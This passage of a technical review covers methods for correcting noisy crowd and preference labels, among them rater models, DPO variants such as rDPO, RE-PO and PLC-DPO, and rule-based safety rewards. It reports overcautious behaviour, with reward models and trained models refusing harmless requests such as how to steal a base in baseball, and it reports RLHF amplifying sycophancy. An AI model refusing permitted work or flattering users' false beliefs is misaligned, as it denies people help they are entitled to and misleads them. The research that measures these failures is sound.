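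The rule's strength is also less principled than the derivation suggests. Chen and colleagues set the target at full satisfaction, which no mixture of labels can reach when the rule has intermediate values. The multiplier therefore always rises to its limit, $C$, instead of settling at a calculated value. Someone has to choose $C$, and Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on 3,000 reviews and 2,000 news sentences with known answers.

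A rule's strength determines which majorities it can overturn. Suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time and the network is undecided about the whole sentence. A three-to-two vote gives odds of 4 to 1 for the majority's label, a four-to-one vote gives 64 to 1, and a unanimous vote gives 1,024 to 1. A rule that divides these odds by 55 reverses the three-to-two vote, but the four-to-one majority's label still has a probability of 54% and the unanimous label 95%.

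### Effects on a rater's estimated reliability

After each round, Chen and colleagues re-estimate every rater's confusion matrix from the mixed target:

$$\pi^{(j)}_{mn} = \frac{\sum_i q_f(t_i = m)\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = n]}{\sum_i q_f(t_i = m)}$$

The sums cover the items that rater $j$ labelled, and $\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=n]$ is 1 if the rater gave item $i$ the label $n$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, each "negative" answer counts as 0.42 of a mistake based on the votes alone and 0.70 with the rule. The "positive" answer drops from 0.58 of a mistake to 0.30.

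Counting these labels as errors changes how much the rater's votes count on every other item. Suppose a rater labels 100 reviews and is right on 80% of the 85 that don't contain a "but". On the other 15, the rater always goes by the first clause, whose sentiment is the opposite of the second's. If the corrected labels follow the rule, the rater's estimated accuracy is 68%, and each of the rater's votes multiplies the odds by about 2.1 instead of 4, even on reviews without a "but". This is reasonable if the mistakes come from careless reading in general, but the confusion matrix can't describe a rater who misjudges contrasts and does well on everything else.

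The same arithmetic lowers good raters' estimated accuracy when a rule is false. If a perfect rater's correct labels contradict a fully enforced false rule on 15 of 100 items, the rater's estimated accuracy drops to 85%. If they contradict it on 60 items, the estimate drops to 40%. Below 50%, the calculation treats a vote for one label as evidence for the other, even on the 40 items where the rule and the rater don't conflict. Raters whose mistakes happen to match the rule gain weight, and their votes then move $q_a$ towards the rule before the next projection moves it further.

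With preference labels, a rater who often chooses well-presented but wrong arithmetic would therefore lose influence over comparisons of poems. A separate confusion matrix for each kind of prompt would prevent this, but each matrix would be estimated from fewer labels. Raykar and colleagues offer another safeguard, a prior that acts like imaginary past labels from a trusted rater. Adding 100 such labels, 80% of them correct, would raise the 68% estimate to 74%. A designer could also estimate reliability from $q_a$ instead of $q_f$. The rule would still have some influence on the estimate, because the network learns from $q_f$ and its predictions are used to compute $q_a$.

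### Results on entity labels

The entity experiment used 5,985 news sentences that 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, had labelled. Compared with the true labels, the workers' F1 scores ranged from 17.6% to 89.1%. An entity counted as correct only if its type and its exact words matched. The table shows how well each method recovered the true training labels in this experiment and in the one on film reviews:

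| Method | Entities (F1) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.3 | 88.58% |
| Dawid-Skene rater model | 74.4 | 91.48% |
| Rater model and network, no rules | 75.0 | 91.63% |
| Best competing aggregation method | 77.4 | 91.76% |
| Rater model, network and rules | 79.1 | 91.82% |

Word-by-word voting can create an illegal sequence even when every rater's own tags are legal. Suppose two of five raters tag "FC Barcelona" as an organization. One tags only "Barcelona" as an organization, one tags only "Barcelona" as a place, and one misses the name. "FC" gets three votes for O, and the most common tag for "Barcelona" is I-ORG, with two votes. This sequence is illegal because I-ORG continues an organization name, but O marks "FC" as outside any name. Treating vote shares as probabilities gives the illegal sequence a probability of 24%, more than any other. Once the rule removes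 it, the most probable sequence is B-ORG followed by I-ORG, which is correct although only two raters chose it.

The rule can detect broken names, but not names that everyone missed, because a row of O tags is a valid sequence. This fits the results, in which adding rules raised precision (the share of marked entities that are correct) from 77.2% to 84.9%, but raised recall (the share of true entities found) only from 73.0% to 74.1%.

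Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Applying the rules to the rule-free model's estimated labels, without re-estimating those labels or the raters' reliability, raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.5. The full loop added another 1.6 points, so feedback from the rules to the reliability estimates contributed at most that much. Applying the rules to majority-vote labels lowered F1 from 67.3 to 61.6. Majority voting had found only 58.5% of the entities, and a method can satisfy the rules by removing the rest of a partly labeled name as easily as by completing it.

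The best competing method also uses the tag rules. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, let each rater's error rates depend on the rater's previous tag, so the model can learn, for example, that a rater tends to include too many words in a name. They set the prior probability of forbidden sequences to almost zero. Their method reached 77.4 without a neural network or a separate projection. Chen and colleagues took that figure from the original paper instead of rerunning the method, so the 1.7-point difference is approximate.

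The most informative test used bad rules. Chen and colleagues allowed only one kind of tag before each tag, so I-ORG, for example, could follow B-ORG but not another I-ORG. The recovered training labels scored 75.1, about the same as the 75.3 their system scored with the rules off, so the votes evidently outweighed the bad rules. The trained tagger had no votes when it labelled new text, and its F1 fell from 60.1 to 50.7. When they also applied the bad rules at prediction time, it fell to 1.2. They found that the estimated confusion matrices were close to the true ones under the good rules, but reported no such comparison for the bad rules. The harm to good raters is therefore an inference from the update formula, and this experiment doesn't show how large it is in practice.

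### Results on film reviews

On the reviews, the rule made very little difference. The data had 4,999 sentences with 27,747 labels from 203 workers, an average of 5.55 labels per sentence. With the "but" rule, the recovered labels were 91.82% accurate, 0.19 points more than the same model achieved without rules. That gain, averaged over 50 runs, was statistically significant. The best competing method, GLAD, which accounts for each item's difficulty as well as each rater's skill, reached 91.76%.

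Chen and colleagues suggest that most methods did about equally well because each sentence had relatively many labels. But the entity data had only slightly fewer, with an average of 4.9 raters per document according to Simpson and Gurevych, so the number of labels can't be the main reason the rule helped more on entities.

How often the rules apply explains more. The tag rules apply to every word, whereas Hu and colleagues found a "but" in only about 15% of the sentences in this collection of reviews. Without the "but" rule, 8.4% of the recovered labels were wrong. If errors are as common in "but" sentences as elsewhere, even a perfect rule could have lowered that error rate by only about 1.3 percentage points.

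The "but" rule also relies on weak evidence. It states that the sentence and the second clause agree, but the network has to predict the clause's label. Even when Chen and colleagues trained the network on the true labels, it was right on only 79.3% of new reviews, while the combined votes were right on 91.6% of the training sentences. When the rule contradicts the raters, it does so using a prediction from half a sentence, whereas the raters' label reflects the judgement of about five people. The tag rules don't need such a prediction, and in this respect checking an arithmetic answer or running a unit test is more like applying the tag rules.

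For new reviews, most of the benefit again came from using the rule at prediction time. A network trained on plain majority-vote labels scored 78.1%, and applying the rule to its predictions raised this to 78.8%. The full method's student, which was trained on the corrected labels, scored 78.9%.

### Overconfident posteriors

Whether a rule can overturn a label depends on the probability the rater model assigns to that label, which is often too high. Simpson and Gurevych defend the assumption of independent mistakes by arguing that correlated mistakes usually don't change which label is most probable. That defence is fair when the aim is only to pick a label, but a rule has to outweigh the label's probability, which correlated mistakes can inflate.

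Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared stated probabilities with actual accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets. The Dawid-Skene model was overconfident on average, while the vote shares from majority voting were underconfident. Overconfidence can stop a rule from correcting a label, because the rule can change the odds only by a limited factor. With $C = 5$, a rule of weight 1 can multiply the odds by at most 148, so it can't overturn a posterior above 99.3%. Suppose the evidence justifies 90% confidence in the raters' answer, but the model reports 99.5% because the raters share a bias. A rule that multiplies the odds against that answer by 55 would reverse the label at 90% but not at 99.5%.

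Singer and colleagues propose averaging the model's probabilities with those from other aggregation methods, then raising each result to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they sum to one. Doing this before the projection would give a rule a fairer chance of changing the labels, but choosing $T$ requires some items whose answers are known.

### Later combinations of rules and rater models

In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) use a declared constraint to limit how much two groups, such as men and women, can differ in how often they receive a positive label. After combining the crowd votes, their method raises the probability needed for a positive label in one group and lowers it in the other, which changes the least certain labels first. Because the constraint is applied after the votes are combined,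 a badly chosen one can't lower any rater's estimated reliability. But the constraint is a policy about outcomes, so a label it reverses wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Researchers seem so far to have used rules and rater models separately for preference labels. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) treats simple rules as unreliable raters and estimates how to combine them. On HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, the combined rules agreed with the original labels only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) also uses rules as raters, and averages the scores from selected safety rules to decide which answer is better. Neither approach estimates the reliability of human raters.

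Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the rater model without rules. Each rater has a confusion matrix with three outcomes: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The method replaces the raters' votes with the most probable outcome and drops the pairs it classes as ties. On MultiPref, it classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. The method then gives the remaining pairs more weight in DPO training when reliable raters agree. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model rose from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%.

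This method could apply a projection like Chen and colleagues' just before it picks the most probable outcome. The combination would still need several labels per pair and a record of who gave them. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one rater.

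## Correcting preference labels with evidence from the preference data alone

Many preference datasets lack the repeated labels and rater records that rater models need, so researchers have also looked for evidence that every dataset contains. Some methods compare each label with what a language model has learned from the other labels. Another approach is to write simple rules that imitate raters' choices and use them to label new pairs. Neither approach checks answers against an outside standard, such as by redoing a sum or running a unit test.

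### One noise rate for every label

The first corrections to DPO assumed that random errors reverse a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Write $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ for the DPO loss when the label favours answer $a$ over answer $b$. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

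This keeps the model from becoming too sure of any label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracted the second term instead and rescaled the result, which gives robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random reversals, the rDPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed and the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher. With clean labels, DPO would increase that lead with a weight of 0.12. With the reversed labels included, the average weight is −0.08 for DPO and −0.20 for cDPO, so both shrink the lead, while rDPO's average weight is still 0.12.

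The guarantee requires a known label error rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, and in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. Their bound on the model's error also grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 when 20% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. Neither loss identifies which labels are wrong.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate error probability for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between the two scores. It attributes errors to "external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions", such as distraction or tampering. This assumption excludes errors caused by annotators' shared liking for confident prose.

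### RE-PO's posterior for each label

In *RE-PO* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues treat the correctness of each label as unknown and estimate it with expectation-maximization. Let $p$ be the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer the rater chose really is the better one. Let $\eta$ be the rater's estimated reliability, a single number instead of a confusion matrix. The E-step calculates the posterior probability that the label is correct:

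$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The M-step trains the language model on the recorded label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of that rater's labels. In practice, both updates happen batch by batch.

Suppose the model scores the correct pen answer 2 points above the wrong one, and a rater with an estimated reliability of 90% chose the wrong one. Then $p$ is 0.12 and $w$ is 0.55. The label still pulls the model towards the wrong answer, but with a weight of $w - p = 0.43$ instead of DPO's 0.88. If the correct answer leads by 5 points, the weight falls to 0.05, compared with DPO's 0.99.

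RE-PO reweights labels and rarely overrides them. It calculates the odds that a label is correct by multiplying the model's odds by the rater's, so the label's weight $w$ is greater than the model's probability $p$ whenever the rater's estimated reliability is above 50%. With the DPO loss, the direction of training reverses only for raters estimated to be worse than chance, although Cao and colleagues describe a low $w$ as reversing it.

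The method improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. The length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 40.8% to 44.1%. The training data didn't identify raters, so the method treated all the labels as one rater's. With training on MultiPref, which does identify raters, the Llama model's win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%.

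Some of the labels that RE-PO rated unlikely to be correct do look wrong. One prompt required the topic of a text about a film, given as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers began with the correct number, 13. The rejected answer then added a sentence of explanation, while the chosen one added a series of invented questions and answered them. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% chance of being correct. A verifier that accepted only a bare number would have rejected both answers and left the label unchanged.

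Cao and colleagues also proved that the procedure finds each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. They acknowledge that real models don't meet this condition, and warn that a badly misaligned model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

### How PLC-DPO reverses labels

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, allows for three possibilities. A label may be clean, meaning correct, or it may be flipped. The pair may also be a tie, in which case neither answer should gain much. The evidence is DPO's own margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one:

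$$m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

Margins change in size during training, so the method standardizes them with a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $s$, which gives $z = (m-\mu)/s$. It then computes a weight for each possibility:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\, e^{z/\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\, e^{-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\, e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

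The three weights add up to one. The constants $\pi$ are starting weights, and the constants $\tau$ control how quickly the weights respond to the margin. Each possibility has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\ln\sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}} = -\ln\sigma(-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \ln\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first is the ordinary DPO loss, the second is the DPO loss for the opposite label, and the third is smallest when the two scores are equal. PLC-DPO combines them into $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$ using the weights $q$. It holds the weights fixed within each training step, so the model can't lower its loss by changing them.

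Two safeguards limit the correction. For the first 7% of training, the warm-up, the method uses plain DPO, because the margins carry little information at that stage. After that, a gate measures how far the largest weight exceeds one third, the value it would have if all three were equal:

$$C = \left(\frac{\max q - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{\kappa}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$$

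The correction strength $\gamma$ rises to at most 0.85 in the main experiments, where $\kappa$ is 0.8.

For a label whose margin is one standard deviation below the mean, the flip weight is 91% with the main settings ($\tau_{\text{dir}} = 0.55$ and $\tau_{\text{tie}} = 1.15$) and equal starting weights. After gating, 26% of the loss supports the recorded label, 70% supports the opposite label and 5% treats the pair as a tie. If those shares stayed fixed, the model would settle with the rejected answer about 0.8 points ahead, so this method, unlike RE-PO, can override a label.

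Cho and colleagues describe the weights as "posterior-like", not as calibrated probabilities. One reason for caution is that $z$ measures a margin relative to the average margin, not to zero. Suppose the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.1 then has a flip weight of 85%, even though the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label. In a test with 5% of labels deliberately reversed, "flip" had the largest weight for 26% of pairs, though some of those pairs may have been mislabeled from the start.

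### Win rates and injected noise

The main comparison covers 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. For each combination, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 59.6% |
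| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 55.5% |

PLC-DPO beat the runner-up by five points overall, but almost all of its advantage over DPO comes from two datasets, and about three fifths comes from HH-Golden alone. HH-Golden replaces the preferred answers with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong, and the gain there may come from something other than label correction, such as gentler training. The runner-up is listed as "rDPO", but the description of the experiments cites a paper on length bias for it, so it may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' method. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, slightly worse than DPO, although it showed gains in Cao and colleagues' own tests, which used different training settings.

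The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For one 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO's answers beat DPO's 61.4% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, when Skywork-Reward-V2 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, they won 56.8% of the time on a sample of AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% on Vicuna.

Flipping labels helped more than giving them less weight. On four benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 59.0%, compared with 53.4% for a version that only gave uncertain labels less weight. Removing the option to flip labels lowered the average to 51.6%, and removing the warm-up and the gate lowered it to 48.9%.

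PLC-DPO also copes well with scattered errors, which Cho and colleagues tested by reversing some labels at random before training. With 30% of the labels reversed, the 1.5-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model still beat DPO trained on the original labels 61.9% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 56.9% for the next-best method and 38.8% for RE-PO. On Nectar-60k, where PLC-DPO had no advantage with the original labels, its win rate against DPO trained on the same corrupted data rose to 72.3%.

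### Heuristics fitted to raters' choices

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* builds on data programming, in which a user writes short programs called labelling functions. For each example, a function votes for a label or abstains. A label model then estimates how accurate the functions are from how often they agree, and combines their votes into a probability.

In the simplest case, three functions vote +1 or −1 on evenly balanced labels and make independent mistakes. If $a$ is the accuracy of function A and $c_{AB}$ is the average product of A's and B's votes, then $c_{AB} = (2a-1)(2b-1)$. Three such equations give

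$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

If the three averages are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, A is right either 80% or 20% of the time. Both values fit the votes equally well, as with EM's estimates of raters, so the user has to assume that the functions are better than chance. Shared mistakes also raise the estimated accuracies unless the label model allows for them.

For preference data, the researchers selected functions by comparing the answers raters chose with those they rejected. On average, the chosen answers were longer, harder to read and more repetitive, and contained more numbers and more positive language. The researchers turned each of these tendencies into a function. GPT-4 also suggested phrases that might separate good answers from bad ones, and the researchers kept those that appeared at least 10% more often in one group than in the other.

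The researchers departed from this procedure once. In HH-RLHF, offensive and harmful words were more common in rejected answers, so they wrote functions that penalized such words. In a version of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, harmful words appeared 317 times in chosen answers and 238 times in rejected ones. Following the data would have meant rewarding harmful words, but the researchers left the feature out because the words were rare and they did not expect the pattern to hold elsewhere.

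They then trained reward models on a small set of original labels, with and without additional pairs that the label model had labelled. The scores are F1 scores for predicting held-out original labels:

| Preference data | Original labels used | Original labels only | Best result with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
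| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

The gains were larger when there were fewer original labels, as in constraint-driven learning. They are probably overstated, because the last column shows the best of several runs on the same examples used for the comparison. The MT-Bench result is also based on only 386 test examples. Adding all 51,531 available pairs to the 5,726 original labels, instead of only those above a confidence threshold, lowered the score from 71.6 to 65.6.

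When a prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model mistakenly preferred the answer "What year?" to "1867", which is correct. The human rater had chosen "1867". The researchers note that none of their functions checks facts, and suggest adding one that consults a database or a fact-checking model, which would bring in evidence from outside the preference data.

### Why the labels cannot reveal a bias that raters share

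Both approaches look for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If most raters share a bias, the bias is part of the pattern. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved a precise version of this. In their model, rater $k$ adds $\theta_k$ points to any answer with a certain attribute, such as fluent prose:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

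Here $r$ is the answer's true quality, and $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Suppose fluency adds nothing to true quality, but three raters add 1, 1.5 and 2 points for it. Their votes would be just as likely if fluency were worth 1 point and the raters added 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a constant to the quality of every fluent answer and subtracting it from every rater's bias changes none of the probabilities. Given enough overlap between raters, the labels can therefore reveal the differences between the raters' biases but not the size of any one bias, however many labels there are.

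Ferrara and colleagues tested how such a bias affects DPO. They added a signature to each answer and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names. The original model signed with a woman's name half the time. After DPO, a small model did so 96% of the time. A method built for disagreements between groups of raters removed only 8% of the shift, because the groups agreed. Their own method removed about 90% by adding the bias term to DPO's margin, but someone first had to name the attribute and choose its target rate, which by default is the original model's rate.

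Label correction can strengthen the majority's mistake. If 60% of raters choose the wrong pen answer, ordinary training fits a 60% probability that it is better. If RE-PO assumes that raters are 70% reliable, it treats some of the correct votes as errors, and the best-fitting probability rises to 75%. The same calculation would improve the result if the 60% were right, but the method cannot distinguish the two cases. With PLC-DPO, the warm-up teaches the model to favour the wrong answer, and the later stages may then reverse the labels of the raters who got the sum right.

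The heuristics have the same weakness. If raters shared a mistaken preference for long answers, functions that favour long answers for that reason will repeat the mistake. Measuring success by agreement with more labels from the same source will then reward the error.

Cho and colleagues checked for a related problem, self-confirmation, in which a model reinforces its own early mistakes by reversing the labels that contradict them. They randomly reversed 20% of the labels and found that a reversed pair received a higher flip weight than an unaltered one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this figure almost unchanged. These results are evidence against runaway reinforcement of early mistakes. But random reversals leave the majority of labels correct on most kinds of question, and a longer warm-up gives the model more time to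 learn any bias the labels share.

In a second check, on unaltered data, a high flip weight predicted disagreement between the label and a reward model they call independent, scoring 78% on the same scale. For that reward model, they cite the same Skywork work that supplied the judge for the main results. It is separate from the model being trained, but reward models can share raters' biases, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with style.

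The least favourable result comes from reversing labels on what Cho and colleagues call hard pairs. With 5% of labels reversed, a reversed pair received a higher flip weight than an unaltered one only 29% of the time, well below chance. The figure rose to 49% with 20% reversed and 59% with 30%. They caution that some unaltered labels may also be wrong. Even so, at low error rates the model's margins tended to favour the reversed labels on these pairs, as would happen if the raters and the model made the same mistake.

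### What a pretrained model knows

The best reply is that the language model has evidence the raters' labels don't contain. It learned arithmetic from other text before it was trained on any preference labels, so it may favor the correct answer, 8 dollars, even if most raters chose 24. Cao and colleagues similarly note that they start from strong models that already have good preferences. PLC-DPO's results are consistent with this. With UltraFeedback training, its average win rate was 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 63% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and Cho and colleagues suggest that stronger models have more accurate margins.

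However, this knowledge affects DPO's margin only through what the model learns from other labels. The margin compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, so it starts at zero for every pair, whatever the model knows. If raters choose the correct answer in most other sums, a model that can recognize correct arithmetic may learn to prefer it and apply that preference to the pens. This could correct a single question that most raters got wrong. It would fail if raters usually chose the fluent answer when fluency and correctness conflicted, because the model can learn which of the two to put first only from those pairs.

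Knowledge can also limit the damage from a biased reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that training changes a model's behaviour least when the model is already confident, whatever the user believes. If the reward multiplied the odds of agreeing with a user's false belief by 2.7, a model that agreed half the time would then agree 73% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time. A stronger reward could still overcome the second model's confidence. If it multiplied the odds by 148, that model would agree 60% of the time.

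The reply therefore succeeds to the extent that the correction uses something other than the preference labels. The model's knowledge is hard to inspect, unlike a written rule. Its errors may also match the raters', because people wrote the text it learned from and earlier training may have used human preferences. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their margins can mislead when the model and its frozen copy share systematic errors. Ferrara and colleagues suggest measuring a shared bias with a small set of judgements from people known to be free of it.

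## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety behaviour

A developer's written policy is one source of evidence outside the preference labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers turned a policy that raters were supposed to apply to unsafe requests into a reward that a language model computes.

Raters did not always prefer the replies OpenAI wanted. In one experiment, some raters ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues warn that raters may rely on their own biases when instructions are incomplete.

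Another problem came from missing comparisons rather than mistaken labels. The researchers' first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in their test set. For requests the model should have answered, only a third of the examples included a refusal ranked as bad, so the data held three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of its data. Reversing or reweighting labels would not have fixed this, so the researchers added refusals by hand and trained the model again.

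### From a written policy to a reward

Mu and colleagues used an example policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm that assigns each request a type of reply. A request for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the person's feelings. The model should comply with harmless requests, even those that touch on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

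The researchers broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's values. Rules then rank replies by which propositions are true. An ideal hard refusal must contain an apology and a statement of inability to help, and must avoid 12 other things, including insults, references to a policy and any further content. A reply with a minor style flaw ranks lower, a judgemental reply ranks lower still, and a reply with disallowed content ranks last. An ideal soft refusal lists no resources, so a hotline number counts against a reply even if raters like it.

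A language model acts as the verifier. It answers yes or no to each proposition about the reply, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes one input to the reward. Multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling gives the chance that the reply belongs to each rank. The researchers labelled 518 replies and used them to improve the verifier's prompts.

The total reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

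$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. The $\phi_i$ are the verifier's probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, it might write an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the disallowed content. Whenever the rules rank reply $c_a$ above reply $c_b$, the weights incur a loss of

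$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose the reward model gives a bomb recipe 3 points and a good refusal 1 point. To bring the loss to zero, the weighted propositions must give the refusal 3 more points than the recipe. If the reward model gave the recipe 5 points, the difference would have to be 5. The rules therefore get stronger the further the reward model scores the worse reply above the better one. The 2012 formula from Chang and colleagues had the opposite effect, since it lowered a rule's penalty when the labels often broke the rule.

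This is formally a soft constraint, but the fitted rules override the reward model in nearly every conflict. The combined reward ranked a less-than-ideal reply above an ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests. When the rules rate two replies equally, the reward model, trained on human helpfulness labels, largely determines which ranks higher.

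### Comparison with human safety labels

The researchers compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One learned only from helpfulness labels. Another also learned from safety comparisons by raters who had worked under similar instructions for months, with the missing refusals added. The third learned from the helpfulness labels and the rules. Members of the research team then judged the models' replies without knowing which model had written them:

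| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained on human safety labels even refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball. All three models scored similarly on general tests of ability.

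The F1 score weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally, which few developers would do. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, an automatic check found disallowed content in 4.0% of replies from the model trained with rules and 0.2% of replies from the model trained on human safety labels. A developer who feared unsafe replies far more than needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels. The evaluators also knew the policy well and judged replies by it, so the comparison measures how well the models follow the policy, not whether the policy is good.

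### Correcting an over-cautious reward model

The most direct test of whether rules can make up for flawed labels used smaller models. The researchers kept the reward model trained on human safety labels and added the rules to it. Needless refusals fell from 24.7% to 8.3% of harmless requests, while the share of replies with disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the rules cut needless refusals from 19.9% to 9.2% and unsafe replies from 3.2% to 2.1%. (The paper's table appears to swap two column headings in most rows; these figures follow the reading that its text supports.)

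The rules outweighed each reward model's scores during training, without correcting the model or changing the labels. When the researchers started from the helpfulness reward model instead, the rate of needless refusals was 6.3%, so the over-cautious labels had little effect once the rules were added.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 point for an ideal reply down to −1 for disallowed content. This produced fewer unsafe replies than the fitted weights (3.8% against 5.5%) but more needless refusals (9.7% against 6.3%). Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten cut unsafe replies to 1.4% but raised needless refusals to 12.3%. The F1 scores differed by only about a point. Fitting the weights saves the developer from picking each number, but the developer must still judge how many needless refusals to accept for each unsafe reply avoided.

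### What a conflict with the policy shows

A rater who favours the US hotline number has made no factual error, unlike one who prefers the incorrect 24-dollar answer to the pen question. The number is real and could save the life of a user in the United States. The conflict shows only that the reply departs from what OpenAI wanted its model to say to users everywhere. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and settled on a policy, and do not address how to design it.

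OpenAI's policy on refusals has since changed. Under the 2024 example policy, a hard refusal that went on to offer other useful information was less than ideal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how GPT-5's safety training rewards refusals that suggest constructive alternatives. A rater who preferred such a reply would have broken the 2024 policy but followed the one in place a year later.

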